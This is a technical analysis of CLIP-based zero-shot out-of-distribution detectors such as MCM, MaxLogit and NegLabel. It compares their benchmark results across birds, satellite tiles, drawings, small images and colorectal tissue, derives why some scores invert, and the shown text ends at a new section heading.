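Because a common shift makes no difference, we can subtract the average cosine $\bar c$ first and work with the deviations $d_k=c_k-\bar c$, which add up to zero. When the temperature is large compared with these deviations, $e^{d_k/T}$ is close to $1+d_k/T$. The denominator then adds up to about $K$, because the deviations cancel, and what remains is

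$$S_{\text{MCM}}\approx\frac1K+\frac{1}{KT}\left(\max_k c_k-\bar c\right).$$

Since $K$ and $T$ are the same for every image, ranking images by MCM is almost the same as ranking them by the maximum minus the mean. The approximation works because CLIP's cosines usually differ by a few tenths at most, which is small compared with the standard temperature of 1. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced MCM with the plain difference, FPR95 changed by less than 0.2 points on their core benchmarks. The formula also explains why Ming and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 1 to 10 hardly affected their results. In that range, changing the temperature rescales all the margins together without changing their order.

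For example, suppose an ID image has cosines of 0.34, 0.31 and 0.31 with three class names, and an outlier has 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18. The ID image matches every name better than the outlier matches any. MaxLogit gives 0.34 for the ID image and 0.24 for the outlier, which is the right order. But the ID image's best cosine is only 0.02 above its average of 0.32, while the outlier's is 0.04 above its average of 0.20, so MCM gives 0.340 for the ID image and 0.347 for the outlier, which is the wrong order. Adding 0.10 to each of the outlier's cosines would leave its MCM at 0.347.

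The proof by Ming and colleagues that the softmax reduces errors doesn't rule this case out. The example meets its assumption about outliers' cosines, because the two lower ones are identical. But the proof also requires a temperature above

$$T_{\min}=\frac{\lambda\,(K-1)\,(\lambda_0+\delta-s_2)}{K\lambda-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the MCM threshold, $\lambda_0$ the MaxLogit threshold, $s_2$ the outlier's second-best cosine and $\delta$ the small spread that the assumption allows. If both thresholds sit at the ID image's own scores, then $\lambda$ is 0.340, $\lambda_0$ is 0.34, $s_2$ is 0.18 and $\delta$ is practically zero. That puts $T_{\min}$ at about 5.4, so the guarantee doesn't apply at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature doesn't rescue it, because the threshold $\lambda$ moves as well. At a temperature of 10, $\lambda$ falls to 0.334 and $T_{\min}$ climbs to about 53.

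Substituting the approximation for MCM into this condition shows that, roughly, the sharpness of ID images at the threshold must exceed $\lambda_0+\delta-s_2$, the difference between their level and the outlier's second-best cosine, plus the small allowance. In the example, the sharpness is 0.02 and the difference in level is 0.16, so the condition fails. For 100 ImageNet classes with plants as outliers, the estimates of Ming and colleagues give about 0.10 and 0.06, so the condition holds. The theorem is sound, but it covers cases where sharpness is already the stronger of the two signals.

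Neither signal is better in general. De la Jara and colleagues show a texture that matches the class names strongly, but none clearly better than the rest. MaxLogit would tend to accept it because its level is normal, even though its sharpness isn't. They also show a street scene with a bus that matches "truck" clearly better than any other class name, so MCM would tend to accept it even though the match is weak in absolute terms.

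### Birds

On birds, MCM accepts 23% of the outliers and MaxLogit accepts 2%. All 200 class names are kinds of bird, so a picture of a bird is likely to match many of them. This raises both its best cosine and its average, leaving little margin between the two. A picture of anything else matches the whole list poorly. De la Jara and colleagues found that the overall level of the cosines, which MCM cannot use, was enough to separate the birds from the outliers almost perfectly.

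In the run with all images, MCM puts most pairs in the right order on birds, so it isn't inverted here. Its AUROC is 94.1%, compared with 98.7% for MaxLogit. MSP does much worse, at 68.1%, probably because the two best names often have close scores when species are similar.

An earlier experiment by Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, supports the result. They ran both scores as baselines for their own method, EOE, with the same encoder and the four classic outlier collections. With bird names, MaxLogit had an average FPR95 of 0.19% and MCM 7.10%. With ImageNet-1K names, MCM did better, as it had for Ming and colleagues. MCM also accepts a similar share of the iNaturalist plants in both studies, 9.8% in the test by Cao and colleagues and 10.5% in the audit. The audit's higher average for MCM comes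 largely from the near collections, SSB-hard (47.2%) and NINCO (29.9%).

These low error rates are for telling birds from things that aren't birds. Someone running a bird-identification service would worry more about species missing from the list. Cao and colleagues tested this by making a random half of the species in-distribution and the other half outliers. MaxLogit's FPR95 rose to 76.9% and MCM's to 83.6%. MaxLogit still did better, but its lead matters much less when both detectors accept most of the outliers. Even when Cao and colleagues gave their own method the correct names of the missing species, its FPR95 was 61.2%, which suggests that the encoder itself separates many of these birds poorly.

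De la Jara and colleagues class birds, pets and food together as datasets where level separates ID images from outliers. Experiments by Cao and colleagues show that the choice of outliers also matters. With food as the ID images, MaxLogit made fewer errors than MCM on plants and on both collections of scenes, but about twice as many on textures (8.3% against 4.0%), so MCM was ahead on average. In the audit, which used a different mix of outliers, MaxLogit leads on food by 6% to 10%. With pet breeds as the ID images, MaxLogit leads on all four classic collections, but MCM has a small lead when the outliers are other breeds (63.9% against 65.7%). Whether level or sharpness works better therefore depends on both the ID images and the outliers.

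### Satellite tiles: an inversion

EuroSAT consists of 27,000 labelled images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. Helber, Bischke and colleagues sorted them into ten kinds of land use and land cover in *EuroSAT* (2017). *Current Trends in Deep Learning for Earth Observation* (2022) lists these as Annual Crop, Forest, Herbaceous Vegetation, Highway, Industrial, Pasture, Permanent Crop, Residential, River and Sea/Lake.

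MCM does far worse than chance on EuroSAT, although De la Jara and colleagues write that it approaches chance because the tiles match none of these names sharply and sharpness therefore carries little information. The FPR95 of 98% seems consistent with their explanation, since guessing gives 95%, but their full table also lists an AUROC of 20.2%, where chance would be 50%. In about four out of five pairs of a tile and an outlier, MCM ranks the outlier as more familiar. Sharpness therefore carries a good deal of information on EuroSAT, but a sharper match suggests an outlier.

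Three of their results fit together once we split the best cosine into two parts:

$$\max_k c_k=\bar c+\left(\max_k c_k-\bar c\right).$$

Energy, which is close to the average match $\bar c$ at the temperature they use, has an AUROC of 95.9%. MCM, which follows the term in brackets, has 20.2%, and MaxLogit, the sum of the two, has 69.3%. So the tiles match the ten names better on average than the outliers do, but the outliers tend to favour one name over the rest. The second pattern is the reverse of the usual account of MCM, in which the outlier is the image that matches all the names about equally.

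The split also qualifies the claim that level separates EuroSAT. MaxLogit does much better than MCM, but it still accepts 57% to 61% of the outliers, depending on the run. The average match separates the tiles well, but MaxLogit also includes the misleading margin, which cancels much of that advantage.

The wording of the template may contribute. "A photo of" fits an ordinary photograph better than a view from orbit, and a picture with grass in the background might well favour "Pasture" over "Industrial". This is a guess, and De la Jara and colleagues did not test a wording such as "a satellite image of".

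### Are the outliers outliers?

The outliers in the EuroSAT test are ordinary photographs. NINCO, for example, includes caracals, octopuses, bagpipes and cupcakes (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*). None of the collections was built to provide satellite images of land types missing from EuroSAT's list. The test therefore measures whether a detector can tell a satellite tile from a photograph, which a system that receives only satellite images would never need to do. High scores on it are as misleading as low ones. Mahalanobis's perfect score is no evidence that it would detect a satellite image of a missing land type, such as a glacier.

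In the FMoW test by Noda and colleagues, described earlier, both the in-distribution images and the outliers were satellite images, and MCM's AUROC was 52.8%, close to guessing. On EuroSAT, where the outliers were photographs, MCM's score was strongly inverted. The comparison is loose because the two datasets have different classes and images, but the inversion probably depends on the choice of outliers, and reversing the EuroSAT score would probably not help detect unfamiliar land.

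Some outliers may also belong to the named classes after all. Researchers selected these collections to avoid ImageNet's classes. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, picked 110 plant classes absent from ImageNet-1K and sampled 10,000 images. *NegRefine* (2025) describes OpenImage-O as 17,632 images that people had checked against the same 1,000 classes. These checks do not rule out overlap when the user supplies a different list of classes. De la Jara and colleagues say they did not filter for overlap with the new lists because they had no complete mapping between the labels, and they call these rows stress tests rather than strict tests of new categories.

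The overlap is certain in the row for Food-101, the audit's food dataset. The class list that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein published for NINCO names Food-101 as the source of its images of chicken quesadilla, crème brûlée and cupcakes. When Food-101's dishes are the ID classes, at least 279 of NINCO's 5,879 images, or 4.7%, show dishes from those classes but are counted as outliers. A detector that treated these images like other ID images would have an FPR95 of about 4.5% on NINCO even if it made no real mistakes. MCM's FPR95 in the full run is 16.6%, so the overlap could explain about a quarter of its errors there.

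For EuroSAT, the plant photographs are the most likely cause of the inversion. The class name "Herbaceous Vegetation" fairly describes many photographs of wild plants, and "Forest" describes some others. A photograph that matches one of these names well and "Highway" badly would have high sharpness, which is the pattern behind the inversion. This explanation is an inference from the results of De la Jara and colleagues, who do not report which names the plant photographs matched, and no source shows that this happened.

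The plants can't be the whole cause. MCM accepts 100% of them, but it also accepts 99.8% of SSB-hard, 99.8% of NINCO and 98.9% of OpenImage-O. The AUROC of 20.2% is an average over the four collections. Even if the plants had an AUROC of zero, the lowest possible, the other three would average only 26.9%, a clear inversion. Those three may include some vegetation too, such as NINCO's 100 pictures of pitcher plants, but they also include subjects unrelated to land cover, such as caracals and cupcakes.

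There is better evidence that the plants are a special case. De la Jara and colleagues propose a repair that rejects an image if either its level or its sharpness is unusually low. Applied to MCM on EuroSAT, it reduced the share of outliers accepted to 54.7% for SSB-hard, 44.2% for NINCO and 62.3% for OpenImage-O, but only to 99.0% for the plants. The plants were also the hardest outliers to reject with two other encoders after the repair. With bird, food or pet names on CLIP, the repaired score accepted at most 0.5% of the same plant photographs, so they aren't inherently hard to reject. The most likely explanation is that they match EuroSAT's vocabulary in both level and sharpness.

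Whether accepting them is an error depends on what the user meant by the names. A close-up of a herb fits the literal meaning of "Herbaceous Vegetation", but a user who classifies land from satellite images would want it rejected, and the ten names alone do not make that clear.

### Drawings and paintings

Quickdraw behaves much like EuroSAT. MCM accepts 97% of the outliers, MaxLogit 40% and Energy 16%. De la Jara and colleagues give the same explanation, that simple line drawings match no class name sharply. In the full run, MCM's FPR95 is between 97.6% and 99.7% on each of the four collections. Values above 95% mean that, at the chosen threshold, an outlier is more likely to pass than a drawing. The ranking could still be correct over the whole range of scores. AUROC would show whether it is, but De la Jara and colleagues report it only as an average over DomainNet's styles.

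Neither level nor sharpness helps much on paintings and infographics. The five scores that rely on class names accept between 83% and 99% of the outliers on paintings and between 86% and 100% on infographics. Mahalanobis accepts 90% and 81%, and only NegLabel gets as low as about half. The five class-name scores do nearly as badly on sketches and clip art, where each accepts at least 82% of the outliers, but Mahalanobis accepts only 56% on sketches and 37% on clip art.

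Painting is also the dataset whose ranking correlates at 0.85 with ImageNet's. A user who picked GL-MCM because it leads the class-name scores on ImageNet would have had the best of those scores on Painting too, but would still have accepted 83% of the outliers. A ranking can carry over to a new domain even when no detector near the top is fit for use there.

Artistic style explains only part of the difficulty. The full run includes DomainNet's ordinary photographs, which have the same class names and outliers as the drawings and paintings. MCM's average FPR95 is 70.3% on the photographs and 94.1% on the paintings, so style adds about 24 points to an already high error rate. Some of the remaining error may come from overlap between the outliers and DomainNet's classes. Huang and Li chose the plant outliers to avoid ImageNet's classes, not DomainNet's, and MCM accepts 60.0% of them when the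 ID images are DomainNet's photographs, compared with 31.9% when they are ImageNet's.

The results on the two kinds of drawing are the hardest to explain with any simple rule about domains. Quickdraw and the sketches use the same class names, outliers and encoder. MaxLogit accepts 40% of the outliers on Quickdraw and 97% on the sketches. Energy accepts 16% and 99%, and Mahalanobis accepts none and 56%. Someone using the audit to choose a detector for drawings could find Energy recommended or ruled out, depending on which of the two datasets they looked at.

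## Digits, small photographs and textures: when extra words stop helping

NegLabel, the detector that compares an image with thousands of words besides the class names, works better on drawings and paintings than scores that use only the class names, such as MCM. It accepts 42% of the outliers on sketches and 50% on paintings, while MCM accepts 88% and 90%. On the photographs of Pascal VOC, NegLabel accepts 20% and MCM accepts 52%. NegLabel beats MCM on all fourteen datasets that De la Jara and colleagues tested against ImageNet's outlier collections, but it does worse than MCM on the other three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

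### How the words enter the score

NegLabel uses roughly 10,000 words, the 15% of WordNet's nouns and adjectives farthest from the user's class names. It selects them without any images from the new domain or information about likely outliers.

The score is the class names' share of the softmax, and small differences in cosine can change it a lot because the temperature is 0.01. A phrase whose cosine is 0.02 higher than another's gets $e^{0.02/0.01}=e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much weight. An image that matches one outside word slightly better than its own class name can therefore lose most of its score.

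CSP (Conjugated Semantic Pool) keeps NegLabel's formula but changes the words. *NegRefine* explains that CSP attaches WordNet's adjectives to a fixed set of general nouns such as "area", "creature" and "item", producing phrases like "pinnate-leaved item". Such a phrase describes a broad group of things, so it can match an outlier whose exact name is missing from the list.

### The same words with opposite results

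NegLabel's FPR95 is 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on MNIST. De la Jara and colleagues also ran CSP on five of the datasets, using every test image. In that run, shown below (FPR95, in per cent), the gaps between MCM and NegLabel are within a point of these.

| ID classes | MCM | NegLabel | CSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 60.0 | 46.2 | 41.5 |
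| ImageNet-200 | 32.2 | 29.3 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 36.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.4 | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| MNIST | 30.8 | 69.0 | 56.7 |

CSP improves on NegLabel everywhere but still accepts far more outliers than MCM on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 is slightly lower than MCM's, but its AUROC is also lower, at 74.7% against 76.6%. In all of these results, the detectors still rank in-distribution images above outliers more often than not. Even on MNIST, NegLabel has an AUROC of 76.4%, though MCM reaches 93.5% without any extra words.

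In the audit, between 89.5% and 93.0% of the words NegLabel chose for the digits were the same as for ImageNet, which rules out the explanation that it picked worse words for the digits. Two unrelated selections of 15% of the words would share only about 15% of their words. The selection hardly adapts to the user's classes, perhaps because many WordNet entries are obscure enough to be far from any ordinary class name.

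De la Jara and colleagues conclude that WordNet covers ImageNet-style tests well and other domains poorly. The overlap doesn't establish this, because the ID images, the class names and the outliers all changed with the dataset, and any of the three could have caused the reversal.

### Does the list suit the domain or the outliers?

The fourteen datasets on which NegLabel beats MCM include satellite tiles, line drawings and birds, so an unusual domain alone does not make the word list fail. But all fourteen were tested against ImageNet's outliers, while the outliers for CIFAR and MNIST include house numbers, letters and items of clothing. Whether the word list helps may therefore depend on the outliers rather than the domain. This is an inference, because De la Jara and colleagues did not test the MNIST digits against ImageNet's outliers.

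Two other experiments support this. *NegRefine* reports NegLabel's results when sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes replace the photographs, while the class names, the outside words and the outliers stay the same. The average FPR95 rises only from 35.1% to 36.6%. Changing the outliers has a much larger effect. *OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists results for each of the four classic outlier collections, with ImageNet photographs as the ID images throughout. NegLabel's FPR95 is 29 points lower than MCM's on the iNaturalist plants (1.9% against 30.9%), but only 9 points lower on the scenes of Places (35.6% against 44.7%).

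WordNet contains many plant names, and *NegRefine*'s examples of outside words include "tickseed sunflower", "corn marigold" and "velvetleaf". Such a list would plausibly work best on photographs of plants. The earlier Fi-ImageNet-1k experiments also fit this reading, because NegLabel improved when the words came closer to what the outliers showed. However, the contamination of Places probably accounts for part of the small gain on Places.

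### The same outliers with satellite images

Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *COOkeD* that the outliers alone do not decide the result. To test CLIP outside what they call its "comfort zone" of everyday objects, they used two less familiar datasets as well as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

PatternNet contains satellite images of 38 kinds of land use and landmark. Nineteen of them, such as "golf course", "bridge" and "oil well", were the named classes, and the other 19, including "harbor" and "forest", were near outliers. DTD, the Describable Textures Dataset, contains close-ups in 47 categories, of which 23 were named and 24 held out. Far outliers for both datasets came from CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, MNIST, and images of house numbers and scenes, plus the held-out images of the other dataset.

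The table gives AUROC in per cent with the ViT-B/16 encoder. The last column shows the paper's own method, also called COOkeD, which adds classifiers trained on labelled ID images.

| ID classes | Outliers | MCM | NegLabel | COOkeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternNet | Near | 71.9 | 65.9 | 92.5 |
| PatternNet | Far | 86.8 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| DTD | Near | 61.8 | 55.0 | 79.4 |
| DTD | Far | 86.9 | 90.7 | 97.9 |
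| CIFAR-100 | Near | 73.6 | 70.1 | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 79.1 | 66.8 | 90.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 68.9 | 73.2 | 76.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 91.3 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

The far outliers for CIFAR-100 are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes, and NegLabel averages 66.8% on them. PatternNet's far outliers include the same kinds of image from the same sources, yet NegLabel averages 98.5%. It must have scored at least 90.9% on each of the six collections in that average. NegLabel can therefore recognise these images as outliers when the ID images are satellite photographs, but it often fails when the ID images come from CIFAR-100.

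So the ID images or their class names must matter too. Poor recognition of the classes is probably not the cause, because CLIP's accuracy is similar on CIFAR-100 (66.5%) and PatternNet (70.1%), and NegLabel also does badly on CIFAR-10, where CLIP's accuracy is almost 90%.

Image size is a more plausible cause. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide and MNIST digits 28, and enlarging them to 224 for CLIP blurs them. The blur may lead an ID picture to match unrelated words about as often as an outlier does, whereas NegLabel's counting argument, described in the first section, relies on outliers matching them more often. This is a guess, and De la Jara and colleagues do not report which words the small pictures matched.

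The encoder also affects the results. On CIFAR-100, NegLabel averages slightly more than MCM with the coarser ViT-B/32, 76.4% against 74.4%, but trails it by almost 13 points with the larger ViT-L/14. A gap in WordNet's coverage should hurt NegLabel with every encoder, so it doesn't seem to explain this difference on its own.

### Outliers from the same domain

PatternNet provides a test that EuroSAT lacked, with satellite images as both the ID images and the outliers. NegLabel does worse than MCM on near outliers with all three encoders, by 6 to 8 points on PatternNet's satellite images and 2 to 11 points on DTD's textures. On PatternNet with ViT-B/16, the extra words add nearly 12 points on far outliers but take away 6 on near ones, even though both tests use the same ID images, class names and extra words.

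NegLabel's selection rule may be one reason. It keeps words that are far from the class names, and the name of a near outlier is usually close to a class name. A user who lists "parking lot" is unlikely to get "parking space" among the 10,000 words. Liu and colleagues also object that NegLabel's words may miss outliers whose meaning overlaps with the named classes. This cannot be the full explanation, because NegLabel beats MCM by about 4 points on ImageNet's near outliers. Those outliers are mostly distinct objects and species with their own names, and WordNet has many such names.

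Some of the near outliers would be hard for any method that relies on names. In the PatternNet test, "parking space" is an outlier class, and so is "dense residential", although "sparse residential" is in-distribution. In DTD, "dotted" is an outlier while "polka-dotted" is in-distribution. An image of a dotted surface can reasonably match "polka-dotted", so part of the error comes from the benchmark's split between in-distribution and outlier classes.

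MCM reaches 86.8% on PatternNet's far outliers, although it was strongly inverted on EuroSAT against ordinary photographs. Satellite imagery alone therefore does not cause the inversion. PatternNet's class names may help, since most are more specific than EuroSAT's "Pasture" or "Herbaceous Vegetation", but the two datasets were also tested against different outlier collections.

### What a trained classifier adds

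COOkeD combines three classifiers. The first is an ordinary image network, such as a ResNet-50, trained on labelled images of the ID classes. The second is a linear probe, a single layer trained on CLIP's image vectors while the encoder stays frozen. The third is CLIP with class names and no training. Each produces a softmax share for every class, and COOkeD averages the three sets of shares:

$$\bar p_k=\frac{1}{3}\left(p_k^{\text{network}}+p_k^{\text{probe}}+p_k^{\text{names}}\right).$$

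The score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $-\sum_k \bar p_k\log \bar p_k$, and higher values mean a less familiar image. Entropy is high when the classifiers are individually unsure, but also when each is confident about a different class, because averaging then spreads the probability across those classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that averaging the three confidence scores instead, which hides this disagreement, consistently gave the worst results.

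On near outliers, COOkeD reaches 92.5% for satellite images and 79.4% for textures, about 21 and 18 points above MCM. Most of this gain comes from the labelled images rather than from combining models. Another comparison tested the parts separately, using a smaller ResNet-18 as the network and the largest softmax probability as the score. The linear probe alone reached 96.3% on near outliers for PatternNet's satellite images, compared with 94.3% for the combination. On textures, the probe reached 80.7% and the combination 77.7%. CLIP with class names reached only 72.5% on the satellite images and 59.6% on textures, so including it may have lowered the combination's scores.

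The probe is also small. CLIP's ViT-B/16 vectors have 512 numbers, so a probe for 19 classes has 9,747 parameters. The probe raises classification accuracy from 70.1% to 99.6% on PatternNet and from 55.8% to 83.7% on DTD.

The combination does better on ImageNet-1K, where its AUROC, averaged over near and far outliers, is 84.1%, compared with 80.7% for the probe alone. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained on a version of CIFAR-100 with about 40% wrong labels, the combination reached 84.0% and the probe 76.9%. A user with clean labels from an unfamiliar domain might need only the probe, but CLIP is useful when the labels are unreliable because it doesn't depend on them.

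COOkeD uses labelled images of every ID class, which the zero-shot detectors NegLabel and MCM do not, so these results don't show that either should have done better with the information it had. With this encoder, NegLabel still scores higher than COOkeD on ImageNet's far outliers, 94.7% against 93.5%.

### The number of class names

A longer list of the user's own class names also makes outliers harder to reject, because they have more chances to match a name by accident. If an outlier's cosines with unrelated names were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 10 would lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. An ID image's highest cosine rises much less as the list grows, since its correct name is already there.

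Comparing ImageNet-200 with ImageNet-1K roughly shows the size of the effect, because both use the same outliers. With ViT-B/16, MCM's AUROC on near outliers falls 15.7 points, from 84.6% with the shorter class list to 68.9% with the longer one. NegLabel's falls 12.9 points. On far outliers, MCM loses 5.6 points and NegLabel loses 3.3. Part of the difference may come from the choice of classes, since the shorter list is not a random sample of the longer one.

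MaxLogit also fell further behind MCM as the list grew in the class subsets that De la Jara and colleagues tested, with eight draws for each size. The trend seems to level off between their two standard lists, as MaxLogit's FPR95 was 13.5 points worse than MCM's with 200 classes and 12.7 points worse with all 1,000. The gap may therefore widen mostly on shorter lists. The calculation with random draws explains why both scores get worse, but not why MaxLogit worsens more.

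### The prompt template

Neither the audit nor *COOkeD* varies the template alone, so the effect of the wording is harder to measure. The closest comparison is between MCM and TAG, which averages scores over several altered prompts. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran TAG's softmax version on five datasets with three encoders. Its average AUROC differed from MCM's by between −3.4 and +1.1 points and was lower in ten of the fifteen cases. Each method kept its own temperature, so these small differences aren't entirely due to the wording.

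The prompt template could also account for some of the gap between NegLabel and MCM in the audit. De la Jara and colleagues used NegLabel's original template, "the nice", for NegLabel and "a photo of a" for the other scores. The template's effect would have to be much larger than TAG's to explain the 38-point gap on MNIST.

For ImageNet's class names, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used OpenAI's edited list, which replaces "vault" with "vaulted or arched ceiling". They call the effect of such edits on CLIP's performance "non-negligible" but give no figure.

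### Outside words that name the user's own classes

A word can be far from most class names and still describe one of them. *NegRefine* gives the example of an ImageNet photograph labelled "daisy", whose cosine with its class name is 0.319. The word list includes "african daisy" and "blue-eyed african daisy", which score higher, at 0.342 and 0.348, because CLIP tends to match specific names more strongly than general ones. If we count only these three phrases, the class name receives about 3% of the weight, and the detector wrongly rejects the photograph.

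Proper nouns cause similar errors. A beach photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.275 with its class name, "beach", and 0.315 with "costa rica", although the picture was not taken there. The difference of 0.04 gives "costa rica" about 55 times the weight of "beach".

NegRefine uses a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to remove proper nouns and subtypes of class names from the word list. The model first checks whether a word is a proper noun. If it isn't, the model checks whether it is a subtype of any of the ten most similar class names. This removed 1,749 proper nouns (20.6% of the words) and 307 subtypes (3.6%) from CSP's list for ImageNet. The average FPR95 over four outlier collections fell from 34.5% to 31.9%. Removing these words mainly raises the scores of ID images that the detector had wrongly rejected, so the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images can be higher, which excludes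 more outliers.

NegRefine measures each filter's separate effect only in combination with its second change, a rule for images that match both a class name and an outside word. One photograph shows a bee on a flower and matches "tickseed sunflower" (0.319) better than "bee" (0.302). The phrase "bee and tickseed sunflower" matches better still (0.344), which suggests that the bee is there, so NegRefine raises the score. With this rule in place, removing subtypes lowers FPR95 by another 0.9 points, and removing proper nouns lowers it by only 0.6, although there are far more proper nouns. Both filters and the rule together bring the average to 30.1%, 4.4 points below CSP.

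NegRefine doesn't always beat NegLabel, even with ImageNet's classes. On ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes in other styles, NegLabel has an average FPR95 of 22.3% and NegRefine 22.7%. *NegRefine* also tests on birds, pets, cars and food but not on digits or CIFAR pictures, so it offers no evidence that cleaning the word list would fix NegLabel's largest failures.

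## Colorectal tissue: the leaders on photographs fall below chance

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested MCM and NegLabel on satellite images and on textures, each with outliers from the same domain. Both detectors did poorly, but their AUROC stayed above 50%, which is chance level. When Wisell and Sekeh ran a test of the same design on stained tissue, MCM's AUROC fell to 31.2%.

### Five named tissues and three held out

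The images are small square patches from digitised microscope slides. Laboratories stain such slides with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink, so patches of different tissues have similar colours. The main dataset, NCT-CRC, contains 100,000 patches of colorectal tissue in nine classes.

Wisell and Sekeh left out the background class and used five tissues as the ID classes: fat, smooth muscle, normal bowel lining, tumour, and the supporting tissue around a tumour. The other three classes, debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) and mucus, were the outliers. Each test compares 250 ID patches with 250 outliers, and the benchmark figures are averages over five random seeds.

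This test is more realistic than the one on EuroSAT because a pathology system would receive only tissue images. But the outliers (debris, lymphocytes and mucus) are common in colorectal tumours, and they count as unfamiliar only because the researchers left them off the list.

The researchers repeated the test on two other datasets. CRC-VAL has the same tissue classes from different patients, with different scanning and staining. GCHTID contains stomach tissue. For comparison, the researchers also tested photographs from 100 ImageNet classes against the four classic outlier collections.

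The table gives AUROC in per cent with CLIP ViT-B/16, in order of the results on the iNaturalist plants.

| Detector | iNaturalist | NCT-CRC | CRC-VAL | GCHTID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 98.5 | 43.6 | 67.7 | 51.4 |
| MCM | 97.7 | 31.2 | 37.2 | 39.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1 | 79.6 | 70.8 | 53.5 |
| RCAP | 93.0 | 77.0 | 68.9 | 53.3 |
| SMAP | 92.9 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| GMAP | 92.5 | 78.8 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
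| MMCA | 91.9 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 53.8 |
| QPM | 88.3 | 46.0 | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| MSP | 87.9 | 29.9 | 34.9 | 40.5 |

Wisell and Sekeh developed four of these detectors, RCAP, SMAP, GMAP and MMCA. Each combines how far an image is from the ID images with how closely a machine-written caption of the image matches the class names. QPM compares two sets of class phrases with the image and two with the caption, then averages the highest cosine similarity from each set.

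Energy and MCM are the top two detectors on iNaturalist but rank seventh and eighth on NCT-CRC. MCM's AUROC of 31.2% means that in about 69 of 100 pairs it gives the debris, lymphocytes or mucus a higher familiarity score than the tissue the user named. Mahalanobis moves from third to first even though its AUROC falls by 13.5 points.

The rank correlation between the iNaturalist and NCT-CRC columns, calculated from the table, is 0.13, so the photograph ranking is almost useless for choosing a detector for tissue images. The tissue ranking isn't simply the reverse, though, since MSP, for example, comes last in both.

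### How much could be chance

The benchmark table has no error margins, but the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an estimate. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_1$ ID images and $n_2$ outliers, the standard error is the square root of

$$\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_2-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_2},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For a single test with 250 images of each kind, this arithmetic gives a standard error on NCT-CRC of 2.4 points for MCM and 2.6 for Energy. MCM is 18.8 points below chance, or about eight standard errors, and Energy is 6.4 points below, or about 2.5. Averaging over five independent draws would reduce the standard errors to about 1.1 points and make both inversions clearer.

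However, the formula assumes independent images, and patches from one slide share a patient and a stain. *STARC-9* (2025), which introduces another colorectal patch dataset, reports that NCT-CRC's 100,000 patches come from only 86 slides. If, pessimistically, all patches from a slide carried the same information, there would be only 86 independent images of each kind, and the standard error would rise to 4.0 points for MCM and 4.4 for Energy. MCM would still be almost five standard errors below 50%, but Energy would be only about 1.5 below, which is compatible with guessing.

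The draws can't be fully independent on CRC-VAL either. The dataset has 7,180 images, and Wisell and Sekeh used equal numbers from each tissue class and put 15% of those images in the validation split. This leaves at most about 400 outliers, so five draws of 250 must overlap heavily.

In the separate test split, the worst detector scored 32.9% on NCT-CRC, 40.1% on CRC-VAL and 40.7% on the stomach tissue, so the inversions do not depend on one set of validation images.

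### Where the paper overstates its results

Of the four methods that Wisell and Sekeh say lead on photographs and invert on tissue (MSP, Energy, MCM and QPM), only MCM does both throughout. MSP inverts on all three tissue sets but is the weakest of the nine detectors on iNaturalist. QPM is second to last on iNaturalist, and on tissue it never differs clearly from guessing.

Energy, the best detector on iNaturalist, falls below chance on only one of the three tissue sets, NCT-CRC, and this is the least certain of the below-chance results. On CRC-VAL its AUROC is 67.7%, about seven standard errors above chance and only 3.1 points behind Mahalanobis. Class names can't easily explain the 24-point difference between NCT-CRC and CRC-VAL, because the two datasets share them. The patients, scanners and stains differ, and these differences must have affected the scores of some tissues more than others,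 since shifting every image's score equally would leave the AUROC unchanged.

The paper also describes Mahalanobis and the four related detectors as staying reliable on tissue. They do much better than MCM, but an AUROC of 79.6% still means Mahalanobis puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. On CRC-VAL it gets nearly three pairs in ten wrong.

None of the detectors separates the stomach tissue well. SMAP does best, at 54.2%, less than two standard errors above chance. MCM scores 39.9%, about four standard errors below chance, so it does separate the two groups to some extent, but in the wrong order. This is at odds with Wisell and Sekeh's statement that none of their detectors discriminates on this dataset, which they call a "difficulty ceiling". Reversing MCM's score would give 60.1%, better than any detector in the table, although a user would need labelled outliers to know to reverse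 it.

Wrong labels may contribute to the poor results. *STARC-9* reports incorrectly classified patches in HMU-GC-HE-30K, a stomach-cancer dataset that appears to be the same collection under another name. If a share $a$ of the supposed ID images are really outliers, and a share $b$ of the supposed outliers are really ID, random errors of this kind change the AUROC to

$$A_{\text{observed}}=\tfrac12+(1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

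Labelling errors alone could lower Mahalanobis from 79.6% to 53.5% only if $a+b$ were 0.88, for example if 44% of the labels in each group were wrong. That is implausibly high, so the tissue itself is probably harder to separate. Random label errors also cannot explain why MCM scores below 50%, because they move a score towards 50% but not past it as long as $a+b$ is below 1.

### Similar outliers explain only part of the fall

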